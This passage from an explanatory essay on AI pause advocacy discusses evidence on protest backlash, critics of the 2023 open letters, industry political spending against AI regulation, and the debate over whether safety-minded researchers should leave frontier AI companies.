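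The damage may be narrower than that, or short-lived. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments with 178 and 511 people. In the second, extreme protests made participants more concerned about climate change than moderate ones did. Participants turned against the activists but not the cause. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* also found a backlash against disruptive protests, but the group's later research suggests it fades. Rogers, Özden and colleagues found more public attention to the issue and mixed effects on opinion after activists disrupted the 2023 Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race.

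Most AI campaigners march, lobby and write letters, so these findings are mainly a warning to Stop AI and anyone tempted to go further. The campaigners' peaceful demands carry a different risk, that opponents will reject a modest rule by calling it a moratorium, as Johnson nearly did.

Some researchers who study AI's present harms object to the campaigns for another reason. *Measuring the Machine* reports that virtually all critics of the 2023 open letters thought the letters neglected the problems AI was already causing. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, pointed out that some prominent signatories ran AI companies and could have paused on their own. Campaigners who want a broad coalition may need to answer such critics. Engagious began its research expecting that a message should start with people's current worries about AI before turning to catastrophe.

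The companies' political spending is a more tangible obstacle. In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, who later proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become. One of the fund's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, the month it gave up its promise to pause, Anthropic donated $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

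It would be unfair to blame this opposition on the campaigners for a halt, because the industry would probably have fought transparency rules even without PauseAI. Bores's law requires safety plans and incident reports, and would not pause anything. The same is true of many of the state laws that Republicans in Congress tried to override in 2025. In the Senate, 99 of 100 senators voted against the first attempt. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reports that Trump and House Republicans tried again that November through the annual defense bill. JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said that "Big Tech and its allies" had spent months on the effort.

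### Whether worried staff should leave

A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio, who had advised on the 2023 letter, urged others to follow. He published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* on October 8, 2026. Coxon had already made part of the case. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks but think they have to build the technology themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. He argued that joining the race to speed up alignment should require extraordinary confidence that no better course is available, and he asked researchers who remained to use the moment to demand different conditions.

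Scott Alexander makes the main argument for staying, which is that if no global pause comes, a great deal will depend on the people doing alignment work inside the leading companies. Events in 2026 add another argument, that employees can put pressure on their companies in ways outsiders can't. Only employees could have written the July letter, and it persuaded two companies to endorse it within a day. Much of the force of Coxon's warning came from Hubinger and Marks backing it while they still worked at Anthropic. If they had left years earlier, the company could more easily have dismissed all three as disgruntled outsiders.

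Safety-minded employees who stay at a company have had less influence when their aims conflicted with its plans. Anthropic has more such employees than most of its rivals, but it still gave up its promise to pause and still intends to use AI to build better AI. Their presence also helps the company recruit and reassures customers and officials that responsible people are in charge.

Resignations could still influence what companies do. If companies improve their practices to attract job candidates, as Amodei believes, they should also notice when experienced researchers refuse to work for any of them. Employees can threaten to leave only while they still work at a company, so a group that set conditions for staying and a deadline might achieve more than the same people resigning one at a time. Coxon's resignation drew attention partly because it was unusual, and later ones will probably draw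 less.
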